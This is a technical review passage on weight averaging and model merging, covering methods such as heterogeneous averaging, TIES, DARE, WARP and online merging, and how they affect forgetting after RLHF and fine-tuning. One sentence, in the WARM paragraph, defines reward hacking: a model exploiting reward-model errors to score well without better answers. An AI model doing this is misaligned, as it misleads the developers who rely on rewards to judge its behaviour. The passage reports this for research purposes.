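Lin and colleagues extended this theory to two different tasks in Proposition 5.1 of their paper on the alignment tax. It concerns a classifier with a single layer of features. Model a performs task a and model b performs task b. Each model uses n features, n_o of which they share. With probability p, a feature fails and points to a random class.

They measure the benefit of averaging, ξ, as the mean gain in accuracy over the two tasks:

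ξ = ½[accuracy of average on a − accuracy of model a on a + accuracy of average on b − accuracy of model b on b].

The proposition compares this benefit when the tasks have all their classes in common (ξ_same) with the benefit when they have none in common (ξ_disjoint):

ξ_same − ξ_disjoint = F_p( √2(1 − p)n / √(n + n_o) ) − F_p( (1 − p)√n ) ≥ 0.

F_p is an increasing function that converts the strength of the evidence into accuracy. The first term is the accuracy of the average when the tasks share their classes, and the second is the accuracy of a single model. Averaging helps more when the tasks are similar, but this advantage shrinks as the models' features overlap more, and it reaches zero when the features are identical. When the tasks share no classes, averaging does not help, because model b's features carry no information about task a's classes.

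For example, suppose there are two classes and p = 0.8, so each feature points to the right class 60% of the time. A model with ten features is right about 74% of the time. The average of two such models with no features in common is right about 82% of the time, because it uses twenty independent features. If the models share five features, the formula gives about 77%.

However, the formula appears to describe averaging the models' outputs rather than their weights. Under Lin and colleagues' own definition of an averaged model, a shared feature counts double in the step that selects features and double again in the classifier. It therefore has four times the influence of an unshared feature, whereas averaging outputs would give it only twice the influence. Repeating the calculation with the fourfold figure changes the first term to

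F_p( √2(1 − p)(n + n_o) / √(n + 7n_o) ).

This matches the published formula when the models share none or all of their features, but is lower in between. When they share five of ten features, accuracy is 74%, no better than a single model. When they share more than five but not all ten, the average does slightly worse than a single model. In this simplified setting, weight averaging therefore helps only if the models differ in more than half of their features. A model that has just been through RLHF may well share more than half of its features with its starting model.

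Applying the proposition to a language model also requires an analogy. Lin and colleagues treat the older language abilities as task a and alignment as task b, then argue that the two are most similar in the lower layers, those closest to the input. Better representations of words, for instance, could help with both translation and polite answers. They conclude that averaging the lower layers should help most. The proposition does not prove this, since it covers neither multiple layers nor text generation.

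The proposition also includes an opposing effect. Neyshabur and colleagues compared the features of a pretrained image network with those of its fine-tuned version. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity was highest in the first layer, at 0.62, and lowest in the last group of layers, at 0.05. If language models follow the same pattern, their lower layers are useful for both tasks, but averaging those layers benefits less from variety. The proposition alone does not show which effect is stronger.

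### Averaging one part of the network at a time

Lin and colleagues tested their prediction on OpenLLaMA-3B, which has 26 layers. They divided it into three parts (layers 1–8, 9–17 and 18–26), then interpolated one part at a time between the starting model and the RLHF model, keeping the RLHF weights in the other two.

Averaging only layers 1–8 gave a higher reward and higher scores on older tasks than the RLHF model. Averaging the other parts gave different trade-offs. Lin and colleagues also saw both improvements in models they trained with DPO and PPO. They plot these results without giving exact scores. They saw similar trends in Zephyr-7B-β when they judged its answers with PairRM, a public preference model, so the result does not depend entirely on their own reward model.

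The experiment confirmed the prediction about lower layers, but it did not measure whether the models used different features. RLHF may have changed the lower layers in ways that were of little use to either task. In that case, averaging would help by partly undoing those changes, without any increase in the variety of features. Freezing layers 1–8 during RLHF would be a useful comparison. If that worked as well as averaging, the explanation based on different features would be unnecessary.

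### Heterogeneous model averaging

If layers respond differently to averaging, a single λ for the whole network is unlikely to be the best choice. Lin and colleagues first tried a few unequal combinations by hand, lowering the mixing weight by 0.1 in the last part or in the last two. Some beat the frontier of ordinary interpolation on several benchmarks. They then automated the search in a method called heterogeneous model averaging (HMA), which works as follows:

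1. Train the model with RLHF as usual.
2. Divide its layers into K blocks, three by default, and give each block its own mixing weight.
3. Choose a target λ and require the K mixing weights to average to it. With a target of 0.2, for example, the blocks could have weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.
4. Have the RLHF model answer prompts from its training set, and sample about 2,000 answers from the 5,000 with the highest rewards.
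5. Adjust the mixing weights so that the merged model assigns these answers the highest possible probability. The weights of the two original models stay fixed.

The search uses the high-reward answers in place of the reward itself, so it needs no further reinforcement learning. It also needs no data from the older tasks, because HMA relies on the fixed average to limit forgetting. This control is rough, since two merges with the same average can cause different amounts of forgetting. Lin and colleagues' printed formula for step 5 makes the mixing weights add up to the target instead of averaging to it, probably because it omits a factor of K. Anyone reimplementing the method would need to correct this.

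HMA improved on the frontier of ordinary interpolation for OpenLLaMA-3B after rejection sampling, PPO and DPO. It also beat ordinary interpolation on Zephyr-7B-β in comparisons judged by PairRM. HMA produced the merged Zephyr models that improved slightly on every score in the GPT-4 evaluation, but Lin and colleagues compared them only with the unmerged models because their GPT-4 quota was limited.

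Increasing the number of blocks K from 3 to 6 and then 9 made the results slightly worse. At the same average λ, the reward rose but reading comprehension fell. HMA still beat ordinary interpolation, but the extra blocks let the search overfit to the high-reward answers, which weakened other abilities.

Lin and colleagues saw a similar problem when they used AdaMerging, an earlier method, to set a separate mixing weight for each of the 26 layers. They tuned these weights on labeled reading-comprehension data, and the merged model then did poorly on common-sense questions. A developer who wants to preserve many abilities is unlikely to have tuning data for all of them, which is a good reason to use few mixing weights.

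## Merging task vectors and averaging during training

Developers can interpolate between the weights of several fine-tuned models, or do so repeatedly during training. A developer with one model trained for mathematics and another for code may want a single model with both skills. This merge succeeds if it performs nearly as well as each specialist on that specialist's task. A developer with only one training target may instead want to preserve what the starting model could already do, in which case the merged model has to match the starting model outside that target. Much of the evidence for the best-known merging methods concerns combining skills, so it does not necessarily apply to forgetting.

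### Task arithmetic

Task arithmetic adds together the task vectors (τ) of several models fine-tuned from the same starting model:

new weights = starting weights + λ × (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ).

With one task vector, this is ordinary interpolation. With n task vectors and λ = 1/n, it is the plain average of the fine-tuned models. When there is no data for tuning λ, *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) uses 0.4, a value recommended in earlier work. With five models, this gives each task vector twice the weight it would have in a plain average.

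Crisostomi explains why this works by treating task vectors as approximate gradients. Suppose each model takes one gradient descent step on all of its data. Its task vector is then minus the learning rate times the gradient of its loss at the starting model. The gradients of several losses add up to the gradient of their sum, so adding the task vectors to the starting model gives the same weights as one step of training on all the tasks together. After many steps the match is only approximate, because each model's later gradients are computed at weights the other models never had.

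### TIES and DARE

Yadav and colleagues identified two ways in which simple averaging loses information. One model may need a large change to a weight that the others barely moved, and averaging shrinks that change. Two models may also move the same weight in opposite directions, so that their changes partly cancel. Their method, TIES (trim, elect sign and merge), deals with both problems:

1. Trim each task vector by keeping its largest entries, 20% of them by default, and setting the rest to zero.
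2. For each weight, add up the remaining changes and take the sign of the total.
3. Average only the nonzero changes that have this sign.
4. Multiply the result by λ, which is 1 by default, and add it to the starting weights.

DARE (drop and rescale) removes changes at random instead of by size. It sets each entry of a task vector to zero with probability p and multiplies the remaining entries by 1/(1 − p), which keeps the expected value of every entry the same. A developer can then combine the resulting task vectors by any method.

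The example below merges two invented task vectors with four weights each. Here, TIES keeps three entries out of four, and DARE uses p = 0.5, so it doubles the entries it keeps.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task vector A | +0.6 | +0.5 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| Task vector B | +0.2 | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| **Plain average** | +0.4 | +0.1 | −0.15 | +0.25 |
| A after trimming | +0.6 | +0.5 | −0.4 | 0 |
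| B after trimming | +0.2 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.4 |
| Chosen sign | + | + | − | + |
| **TIES result** | +0.4 | +0.5 | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| A after one random drop | +1.2 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |
| B after one random drop | 0 | −0.6 | 0 | +0.8 |
| **DARE result, averaged** | +0.6 | −0.3 | −0.4 | +0.4 |

The two models' changes to weight 2 have opposite signs, so the plain average nearly cancels them. TIES keeps A's change in full and discards B's, which is good for task A but may hurt task B. On weights 3 and 4, where only one model's change is large, TIES keeps that change at full strength. DARE gives a different result with each random draw, and the average over all draws equals the plain average. DARE does not resolve conflicting signs, so researchers often use it together with TIES.

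With only four weights, DARE's result is mostly noise. A real layer adds up thousands of products of weights and inputs, so the random errors partly cancel. At p = 0.9, the standard deviation of the error is three times the square root of the sum of the squared contributions. If 4,096 changes each contribute the same amount in the same direction, the standard deviation is about 5% of their total. *Language Models are Super Mario* (2023), which introduced DARE, reports that a model's internal representations stayed above 0.95 in cosine similarity to the originals when DARE dropped 90% of the changes. Dropping changes without rescaling the rest usually gave worse results, and the gap grew with p.

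TIES clearly improved on earlier merging methods, but the merged models still scored far below models fine-tuned separately for each task. When Yadav and colleagues merged versions of T5-large, an older language model, the result averaged 76.9 with TIES and 73.3 with task arithmetic. The separate fine-tuned models averaged 88.8, and a single model trained on all the tasks together scored 88.1. On the smaller T5-base with default settings, TIES scored 69.7, below the 73.2 for task arithmetic.

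Trimming might also reduce forgetting, since it returns 80% of the weights to their starting values. Yadav and colleagues found that individual models did about as well on their target tasks after trimming. However, trimming removes only the smallest changes, and they did not measure whether it restored the old abilities.

### Disperse-then-Merge

*Disperse-Then-Merge* (Fu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) used averaging to improve instruction tuning. The team had noticed that as they trained Llama-2 on more instructions, its scores on knowledge and reasoning tests rose at first, then leveled off or fell. Neither removing low-quality examples nor mixing in an equal amount of pretraining text prevented the decline.

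They suspected that the model was learning quirks of the dataset late in training. To test this, they compared how much the loss fell on the training data and on held-out instructions. At the start, the training loss fell about as much as the held-out loss, but by the end it fell close to 20 times as much. Much of the late improvement came from rare words and symbols. This is ordinary overfitting, though it does not prove that overfitting caused the lower benchmark scores.

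Their method has three steps:

1. Divide the 326,154 instruction examples at random into four groups.
2. Fine-tune a separate copy of the base model on each group, using LoRA.
3. Average the four models equally.

The four copies should each pick up different quirks, which averaging weakens while preserving the skill they all learned. Together, the copies need about as much training as one run on all the data.

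On Llama-2-7B, the merged model beat ordinary fine-tuning on all nine benchmarks, by 1.6 points on average. But ordinary fine-tuning had itself improved on the base model in all nine, so there was no forgetting relative to the starting model for the merge to repair. Fu and colleagues use "alignment tax" for the drop from a peak earlier in training. Their tests on Mistral-7B and Baichuan-2-7B are more relevant to forgetting, because ordinary fine-tuning scored below the base model in eight cases:

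| Model | Benchmark | Base model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Disperse-then-Merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K (mathematics) | 39.95 | 38.51 | 43.52 |
| Mistral-7B | MMLU (knowledge) | 62.56 | 62.01 | 62.63 |
| Mistral-7B | OpenBookQA (science) | 32.60 | 31.80 | 32.20 |
| Mistral-7B | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 28.27 | 28.15 | 30.11 |
| Baichuan-2-7B | MMLU | 54.33 | 52.18 | 53.92 |
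| Baichuan-2-7B | ARC-Challenge (science) | 42.15 | 41.72 | 43.52 |
| Baichuan-2-7B | OpenBookQA | 30.60 | 28.80 | 31.00 |
| Baichuan-2-7B | MBPP (code) | 24.20 | 23.40 | 25.60 |

Merging raised six of the eight scores above the base model's and recovered at least half of the loss in the other two. The losses before merging were small, at most 2.15 points, so this is good evidence of a modest benefit.

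Fu and colleagues also averaged several models that had each trained on all the data with different settings. On Llama-2-7B, this did worse than Disperse-then-Merge on all nine benchmarks but better on one of two separate tests of instruction following. The benchmark results support the idea that the models need to see different data, but Fu and colleagues did not exclude a simpler explanation, which is that each model in Disperse-then-Merge trains on only a quarter of the examples and so stops well before the late stage in which scores fall. Their comparison tables do not include the natural control, a single model trained on one quarter of the data.

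They compared averaging weights, as the method does, with averaging outputs, which theory often uses to explain why the method works. The two scored almost the same on MMLU, 50.43 for averaged weights and 50.39 for averaged outputs. They also found that plain averaging did about as well as TIES or DARE.

### Online merging optimizers

In Disperse-then-Merge, averaging takes place once, at the end. *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* describes a way to merge at every step of preference training. The version called OnDARE works as follows:

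1. Calculate the usual update to the weights from the preference loss.
2. Keep a random fraction of its entries and set the rest to zero.
3. Do the same to the instruction-tuning task vector, which is the instruction-tuned model minus the base model.
4. Add (1 − α) times the thinned update and α times the thinned task vector to the current weights.

A second version, OnTIES, keeps the largest entries instead of random ones. Where the two changes have opposite signs, it uses only the larger.

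The extra term pushes the weights further in the direction that instruction tuning had already moved them, whereas interpolation would pull them back toward the instruction-tuned model. Lu and colleagues got their best benchmark average with a very small push, α = 5 × 10⁻⁷, which adds at most 0.05% of the task vector over 1,000 steps.

They trained three models with DPO on about 61,000 preference pairs and tested them on 12 benchmarks. They also measured scores on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of 10, and win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. The last two columns of the table show the differences from ordinary DPO in benchmark average, MT-Bench score and AlpacaEval win rate, in that order.

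| Model | Benchmark average before DPO | After ordinary DPO | Interpolation after DPO | OnDARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 41.8 | 41.8 | +0.2, −0.03, −0.96 | +0.5, +0.24, +0.05 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 57.3 | 58.4 | −0.2, −0.28, −1.65 | +1.1, +0.12, +0.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 57.7 | 58.0 | −1.2, +0.11, +0.02 | +1.3, +0.19, +1.57 |

OnDARE improved on ordinary DPO in all nine comparisons, while interpolation lowered the benchmark average of two models. But again there was little forgetting to prevent, since ordinary DPO did not lower any model's benchmark average. It did lower some individual scores, and OnDARE did not always prevent this. The smallest model's score on agent tasks fell from 70.8 to 67.5 after ordinary DPO and to 65.8 with OnDARE. Its reading comprehension score fell from 52.2 to 50.8 after ordinary DPO but rose to 55.7 with OnDARE.

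It is unclear how much of the gain comes from merging and how much from discarding most of each update. Lu and colleagues note that with α = 0, OnDARE is equivalent to methods such as ChildTuning, which only drop parts of the gradient. ChildTuning did worse than OnDARE on Llama-3-8B, with gains of 0.2, 0.14 and 1.04, but on Qwen1.5-1.8B its benchmark average was 42.1, close to OnDARE's 42.3.

When Lu and colleagues increased the gap between merges from 5 steps to 200, MT-Bench scores fell toward those of ordinary DPO, while the benchmark average changed less. Frequent merging seems to matter more for learning preferences than for preventing forgetting. Merging was most useful when the KL penalty was weak. At β = 0.001, ordinary DPO scored 6.25 on MT-Bench, below the 6.97 of the instruction-tuned model, while OnTIES stayed above 6.9. The method needs extra memory to store the task vector,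 and it works with LoRA only if the developer also used LoRA for instruction tuning.

### WARP

Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, combined three kinds of averaging in one procedure for RLHF:

1. Start several reinforcement learning runs from the same instruction-tuned model. In each run, apply the KL penalty to drift from a moving average of that run's own weights.
2. Merge the resulting models by applying SLERP to their task vectors.
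3. Interpolate between the starting model and the merged one, and use the result as the starting model for the next round.

After the last round, the developer interpolates between the original instruction-tuned model and the final merged model, choosing the interpolation weight λ based on how much drift is acceptable.

The moving average in step 1 changes slowly:

new average = 0.99 × old average + 0.01 × current weights.

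After 100 steps, the starting weights still make up 37% of the average, but after 1,000 they make up less than 0.01%. The penalty therefore holds the model close to its starting point only at first. It limits how quickly the model changes but not how far it can eventually move, so step 3 has to control the total distance.

SLERP matters more in step 2 than in Hu and colleagues' calibration experiments, where it gave nearly the same result as a straight average. Hu and colleagues applied it to complete sets of weights, while Ramé and colleagues apply it to task vectors, which can point in very different directions. If two task vectors have the same length and are at right angles, their straight average is only 71% as long as either one. SLERP keeps the full length and so preserves more of what the runs learned. Step 2 is meant to combine the strengths of separate runs, and step 3 to recover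 abilities from pretraining.

In experiments on Gemma 7B, Ramé and colleagues report that WARP achieved higher rewards than ordinary training at the same KL divergence from the instruction-tuned model, and that repeating the procedure improved results further. Comparing methods at equal KL divergence is fairer than comparing a single score, but a model with low KL divergence can still have lost abilities, as Ouyang and colleagues' experiment with a heavy penalty suggests. WARP also takes a lot of compute to train. For example, three rounds with two runs each would mean six reinforcement learning runs.

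In *WARM*, the same group at Google DeepMind (Rame, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) also averaged reward models, but to reduce reward hacking, in which a language model exploits errors in the reward model to score well without giving better answers. A more reliable reward model improves what RLHF teaches, but it does not restore abilities that the training removes.

### Merging after reinforcement learning and after supervised fine-tuning

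How well models merge may depend on how they were trained. In *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained specialist versions of Llama-3.1-8B for mathematics, code, instruction following, logic puzzles and ranking search results. They trained one set by supervised fine-tuning and another with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each answer with others the model gave to the same prompt. They then merged pairs of specialists within each set and tested how much of each specialist's skill the merged model kept.

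| Merging method | Supervised fine-tuning: average score | Reinforcement learning: average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 72.2 |
| Plain averaging | 47.9 (−26%) | 60.1 (−17%) |
| Task arithmetic | 50.6 (−22%) | 66.2 (−8%) |
| TIES | 49.9 (−23%) | 67.1 (−7%) |
| DARE with TIES | 50.0 (−23%) | 67.1 (−7%) |

Ren and colleagues report 61.5 as the first average for supervised fine-tuning, but their five task scores average 65.1. The table uses 65.1, which makes the gap between the two kinds of training slightly larger than they claim.

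With TIES, the difference was greatest on logic puzzles. It was also large in instruction following, where the supervised specialist's score fell from 63.9 to 47.5 while the reinforcement learning specialist stayed at 90.0. Two other reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and REINFORCE++, gave similar results on mathematics, code and instruction following. The advantage also held for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model.

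Part of this advantage may come from the starting point. Before reinforcement learning, Ren and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on mathematics, code and instruction following so that it could earn useful rewards. All the reinforcement learning specialists therefore shared some of these skills, and merging two of them would not remove what both had already learned. This preparation did not include logic puzzles or ranking. On logic puzzles, the reinforcement learning specialist lost 24% with TIES and 56% with plain averaging, while the supervised specialist lost 58% with TIES, so the preparation is unlikely to explain the whole advantage. On ranking, both kinds of specialist lost little. A fairer test would start supervised fine-tuning from the same prepared model.

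Ren and colleagues propose three causes. The first is that reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, to which it already assigns fairly high probability, so its weights need to change less. For mathematics, the length of the task vector was 6.50 after supervised fine-tuning on existing answers, 2.36 after supervised fine-tuning on answers the model had generated, and 0.78 after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also used one-fifth the learning rate, which would shorten its task vectors too.

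The second cause is that updates should shrink as the model improves. Reinforcement learning scales each update by the advantage, the difference between an answer's reward and the average reward. GRPO also divides this by the standard deviation of the rewards. If an answer is either right or wrong and the model is right with probability q, the average size of the advantage is

2 × √(q(1 − q)).

This equals 1 at q = 0.5, 0.6 at q = 0.9 and 0.2 at q = 0.99, so the effect is strong only when the model is almost always right. A model that solved every problem 65% of the time would still have an average of 0.95. In practice, the success rate varies between problems, and problems that the model always solves or always fails produce no update.

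The third cause is that reinforcement learning also uses wrong answers. When Ren and colleagues removed these answers from the updates, the specialists' average score before merging fell from 73.4 to 68.8, and the specialists lost more when merged.

Short task vectors cannot be the whole explanation. Ren and colleagues moved each specialist's weights by the same distance in two directions, one random and one toward a merge with another specialist. The random change did little harm to either kind of model, but moving toward the merge clearly hurt the supervised ones. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry Conflict*, reached a similar conclusion about forgetting when they trained Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on a sequence of tasks. Forgetting had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the size of an update and 0.59 with a measure of how poorly the updates fit the changes already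 in the model. For the largest model, the second correlation was 0.86. The team used this kind of mismatch to control how updates are merged, and their method retained more than other methods that need no old training data.

These results suggest that reinforcement learning may cause less forgetting for averaging to repair and produce models that are easier to merge. However, Ren and colleagues used tasks whose answers a program can check. RLHF normally relies on learned reward models, which may behave differently.

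### Averaging in production

*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), a report on building a language model for a company's internal requests, describes how averaging can fit into a full training process. The developers first used GRPO to train for several goals at once, but the model got worse at following strict instructions as it was optimized for the other rewards. They then ran GRPO separately for instruction following, function calling (using external software tools) and general requests, starting each run from the same supervised model.

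The developers merged the three specialists by SLERP in two stages, adding the general one last. They also tested merging all three at once, which can give a different model because SLERP is not linear. Merging caused some formatting errors, such as malformed tool calls, so they tried correcting these with a short round of supervised fine-tuning. They used merging mainly to combine skills, but it also addressed a kind of forgetting, because training for the other goals had weakened instruction following.

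## Where merging fails, and what it does to safety training

Most of the evidence for merging comes from average benchmark scores, which can hide losses. If a model forgets one fact and learns another, its average stays the same. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert et al., 2025) tracked individual questions instead and concluded that merging does not reliably reduce forgetting.

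### Counting forgotten answers

Harmon and colleagues gave each model the same questions before and after a training stage. They define forgetting as the share of all questions that the model answered correctly before the stage and incorrectly after it, and backward transfer as the share that changed from incorrect to correct. Comparing overall scores shows only the difference between these two shares.

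On a multiple-choice test, luck causes some of these changes. The team's correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or picks at random from k options. For every lucky guess there should be k − 1 unlucky ones, so a model with accuracy a has guessed correctly on (1 − a)/(k − 1) of the questions. This gives an estimate of how much forgetting guesswork alone would produce:

chance forgetting = [(1 − accuracy before)/(k − 1)] × (1 − accuracy after)

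true forgetting = raw forgetting − chance forgetting, or zero if the result is negative.

To illustrate the correction, Harmon and colleagues describe a model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 70% on four-option questions. They put its raw forgetting at 10% and its true forgetting at about 6%, but their formula gives a true forgetting of 8%, because chance forgetting is (0.2/3) × 0.3 = 2%. The 10% raw figure also holds only if the model gained no correct answers. Guesswork alone should produce 2% backward transfer, which would make raw forgetting 12% and true forgetting 10%.

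The formula probably corrects too little for guessing. It assumes that the questions a model guesses on before training are unrelated to those it guesses on afterward, but the model is likely to be ignorant of many of the same facts both times. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers, guesses among four options on the rest, and does not change between tests. Its accuracy is 70%. If it guesses afresh on the second test, 7.5% of the questions will go from right to wrong by chance (0.4 × ¼ × ¾). The formula subtracts only 3%, so the other 4.5% is wrongly counted as forgetting.

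Real models often repeat their guesses, which reduces this noise. Harmon and colleagues suspect that training barely changed INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. It showed 1.3% forgetting and 1.4% backward transfer. Weaker models guess more often, so their results are probably noisier.

Comparing answers question by question, across 12 benchmarks and almost 30 combinations of model and training, showed changes that averages would have hidden. After further pretraining on code, Qwen2.5-7B went from right to wrong on 7.6% of the questions and from wrong to right on 6.2%, so its average fell only slightly. For Llama-3.1-8B after instruction tuning, the figures were 10.8% and 11.4%. Llama's losses were highest, at 25.3%, on two tasks about sports and films, and its largest gain, 19.3%, was in mathematics.

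A question can also count as forgotten because the model answered in the wrong format. Coding models tended to embed their answers in code, and their apparent forgetting was much larger when the prompt contained no worked examples. Harmon and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can count knowledge as forgotten when the model still has it but the test fails to elicit it.

### Merging reasoning and coding models

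Harmon and colleagues merged three 7-billion-parameter models with earlier versions of themselves. Their coefficient is the earlier version's share, so their values of 0.2 and 0.8 correspond to λ = 0.8 and λ = 0.2. Two of the models, OpenThinker-7B and OpenThinker3-7B, were made by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on written-out reasoning. The table shows the estimated percentage of questions that each model could answer on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, after the correction for guessing.

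| Model | OpenThinker-7B | OpenThinker3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model (λ = 0) | 66.1 | 63.8–67.8 |
| λ = 0.2 | 67.3 | 31.7 |
| λ = 0.8 | 62.6 | 24.9 |
| Reasoning model (λ = 1) | 60.0 | 63.8–66.7 |

The ranges for OpenThinker3 are there because its two merges have slightly different baselines, probably from different sets of questions.

Merging helped OpenThinker a little, but erratically. At λ = 0.2, the merged model did slightly better than both of its parents and kept most of OpenThinker's gain in mathematics. The starting model scored 65.3 on the mathematics questions, OpenThinker 72.1 and the merge 70.1. The merge at λ = 0.8, which was closer to OpenThinker, scored only 63.1.

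OpenThinker3's merges often repeated words or phrases and typically gave no final answer. Both parent models worked well, but adding a 20% share of either one to the other was enough to ruin it. This is the kind of loss barrier that Frankle and colleagues defined, and it appeared even though one parent was fine-tuned from the other. The scores may exaggerate how much knowledge the merges lost, because an unfinished answer gets no credit even if the model retains the relevant knowledge.

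Harmon and colleagues' conclusion that merging does not reduce forgetting depends partly on their baseline. Their main text compares each merge with the post-trained model, which shows how much of that model's ability the merge has lost. For OpenThinker, the appendix also compares merges with the starting model, and these results are more favorable to merging. OpenThinker had forgotten 15.8% of the questions in the test's liberal arts category. Merging cut this to 9.4% at λ = 0.8 and 3.7% at λ = 0.2.

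The third test, on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, is hard to interpret. Harmon and colleagues report that mixing in even a small share of the base model's weights made this model worse. But with ordinary interpolation at λ = 0.8, the merge lost 9.5% of the questions relative to the coding model and gained 10.0%, so the average barely changed even though many answers did. SLERP did worse, with losses of 13.4% and gains of 9.3%.

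The paper may also have mislabeled the two models in this test. On common-sense questions, it gives corrected scores of 67.2 for the base model and 70.5 for the coding model, but elsewhere it gives 60.8 for the base model, 67.2 for the coding model and 70.5 for the instruction-tuned version of the coding model. The merges may therefore have combined the coding model with its instruction-tuned version, which would make this a test of undoing instruction tuning rather than code pretraining. The mixing weights also look doubtful, because the merge with an 80% share of the supposed base model forgot more of that model's answers (9.3%) than the merge with a 20% share (6.1%).

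### CapTrack and a wider definition of forgetting

*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) counts any harmful drift in a model's behavior as forgetting. Its evaluation suite has 28 benchmarks in three groups, which cover what a model can do with good prompting, how it behaves by default, and how reliably it carries out instructions. The benchmarks test refusals, answer length, tool use and citations as well as knowledge and reasoning.

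Standard tests can miss much of this drift. After training on legal data, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 0.4% higher on MMLU-Pro and 0.7% higher on IFEval, but its multilingual performance fell by 16.4%. Thede and colleagues report all changes as percentages of the original score, which makes models with high scores look more stable. A loss of 4 points is 5% of a score of 80 but 20% of a score of 20.

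Seven instruction-tuned models received further training on legal or medical data. Another round of instruction tuning on 60,000 examples, half of them from the target field, did the most damage. On legal data, the Llama models' multilingual performance fell by 29.4%, and the Gemma models' tendency to answer incomplete requests fell by 54.9%. DPO did much less damage. Under matched training conditions, the average change was −2.71% after DPO and −12.66% after instruction tuning.

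To reduce these losses, Thede and colleagues used TIES to merge three models of 8 to 14 billion parameters with their starting models. A larger λ improved performance on legal tasks but increased forgetting. They then compared ordinary interpolation, TIES, DARE, and DARE combined with TIES on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after legal training. The choice of method changed the shape of the trade-off but never removed it, and the same was true when they merged after DPO. Merging after instruction tuning and then applying DPO recovered some of the lost legal performance while keeping some of the protection against forgetting.

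The main text reports a similar result for LoRA, with higher ranks learning more and forgetting more. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, raising the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ also increased both learning and forgetting at ranks 8, 16 and 32. Thede and colleagues plot merging and LoRA separately and without exact scores, so it is hard to tell which causes less forgetting for the same gain in legal performance.

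Thede and colleagues describe this as a "no-free-lunch" trade-off, which is fair. If one parent is better at legal work and the other is better at everything else, a model between them will usually lose some of one strength to gain some of the other. Merging can still be useful despite this trade-off. Lin and colleagues found that it beat early stopping, and Thede and colleagues did not test that comparison, so the two sets of results are compatible.

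Two of the three models also gained little legal performance from instruction tuning. On LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, Llama-3.1-8B improved by 9.55%, but Gemma-3-12B improved by only 1.51% and Qwen3-14B by 1.23%. With gains this small, modest measurement errors could change the apparent trade-off considerably.

### Why the results differ

Harmon and colleagues offer two possible reasons why their merges failed when others had succeeded. One is that they merged only two models at a time, while earlier work often merged eight or more. This is unlikely to be the main reason, because Lin and colleagues also merged two models, as did Hu and colleagues.

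They also suggest that training had moved the weights too far, but they report no distances, so this remains untested. The models' answers do not support it. Across the full set of benchmarks, OpenThinker forgot 12.6% of the questions and OpenThinker3 only 8.4%, yet the merges that collapsed were OpenThinker3's. This does not rule out the explanation, because weights can move a long way without changing many answers. Measuring how far each model moved from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct would be a simple first check.

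Hu and colleagues set λ above 1 to increase the weight change between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B. A small increase did little harm, but doubling the change ruined the model.

| λ | MMLU-Pro | IFEval | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 39.8% | 77.1% | 55.8% |
| 1.1 | 38.4% | 75.4% | 55.1% |
| 1.5 | 29.5% | 58.8% | 33.9% |
| 2.0 | 11.6% | 10.4% | 0.6% |

On MMLU-Pro, a single curve describes both the benefit of merging and the damage from extrapolation:

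accuracy ≈ 44.2 − 12.2 × (λ − 0.4)².

This formula fits every score for ordinary interpolation and extrapolation between λ = 0 and λ = 1.5 to within half a percentage point. Instruction tuning took the model past its best point for this test, so moving part of the way back raises the score and extrapolating lowers it. The earlier quadratic example of interpolation therefore describes this model well on this benchmark. On IFEval, the score was highest at λ = 1 instead.

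OpenThinker3 doesn't fit this pattern. A quadratic curve with its best point between two good models cannot produce a collapse between them, so distance alone can't fully explain the failure, and the direction of the change must matter too. Ren and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they found that moving their supervised models toward another specialist hurt them much more than a random move of the same length. The same test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct would show whether the direction toward OpenThinker3 is unusually damaging.

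The kind of training may also matter because reasoning models write long answers. If a merged model had a 0.05% chance of falling into a repetitive loop at each token, it would do so in about 10% of 200-token answers but 92% of 5,000-token answers. A fault that rarely appears in short replies could therefore ruin a long chain of reasoning. Hu and colleagues' multiple-choice tests would be even less likely to reveal it, because they compare the probabilities of the options without having the model write anything.

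This can only be part of the explanation, since OpenThinker also learned from long reasoning and its merges worked. Preference training does not guarantee that merging will work either. Thede and colleagues found the same trade-off after DPO as after instruction tuning, though DPO caused less forgetting.

Different measures can also make similar merges look better or worse. Hu and colleagues' merges often had higher average accuracy than both parents, but nobody has counted how many correct answers the merges lost. If a merge newly gets 12% of the questions right and 10% wrong, its average rises by 2 points, but by Harmon and colleagues' measure it has also forgotten a lot. That measure could be applied to Hu and colleagues' models without further training.

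Some of what CapTrack counts as forgetting may be welcome. After legal instruction tuning, the Gemma models' answers became 39.3% less verbose, which is worse for someone who wants detailed explanations but better for someone who wants short legal summaries. Thede and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity. A merge that restored long answers would improve their stability score even if users preferred short ones.

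### Safety after merging

Interpolation brings back the starting model's behavior along with its abilities, so its effect on safety depends on which model the developer merges back in. Thede and colleagues started from models that already had safety training, and DPO on legal data weakened it. The Llama models' score for refusing unsafe requests fell by 7.1%. Merging toward the starting model should help in such a case, but the merging results do not confirm this because they combine refusals with every other capability.

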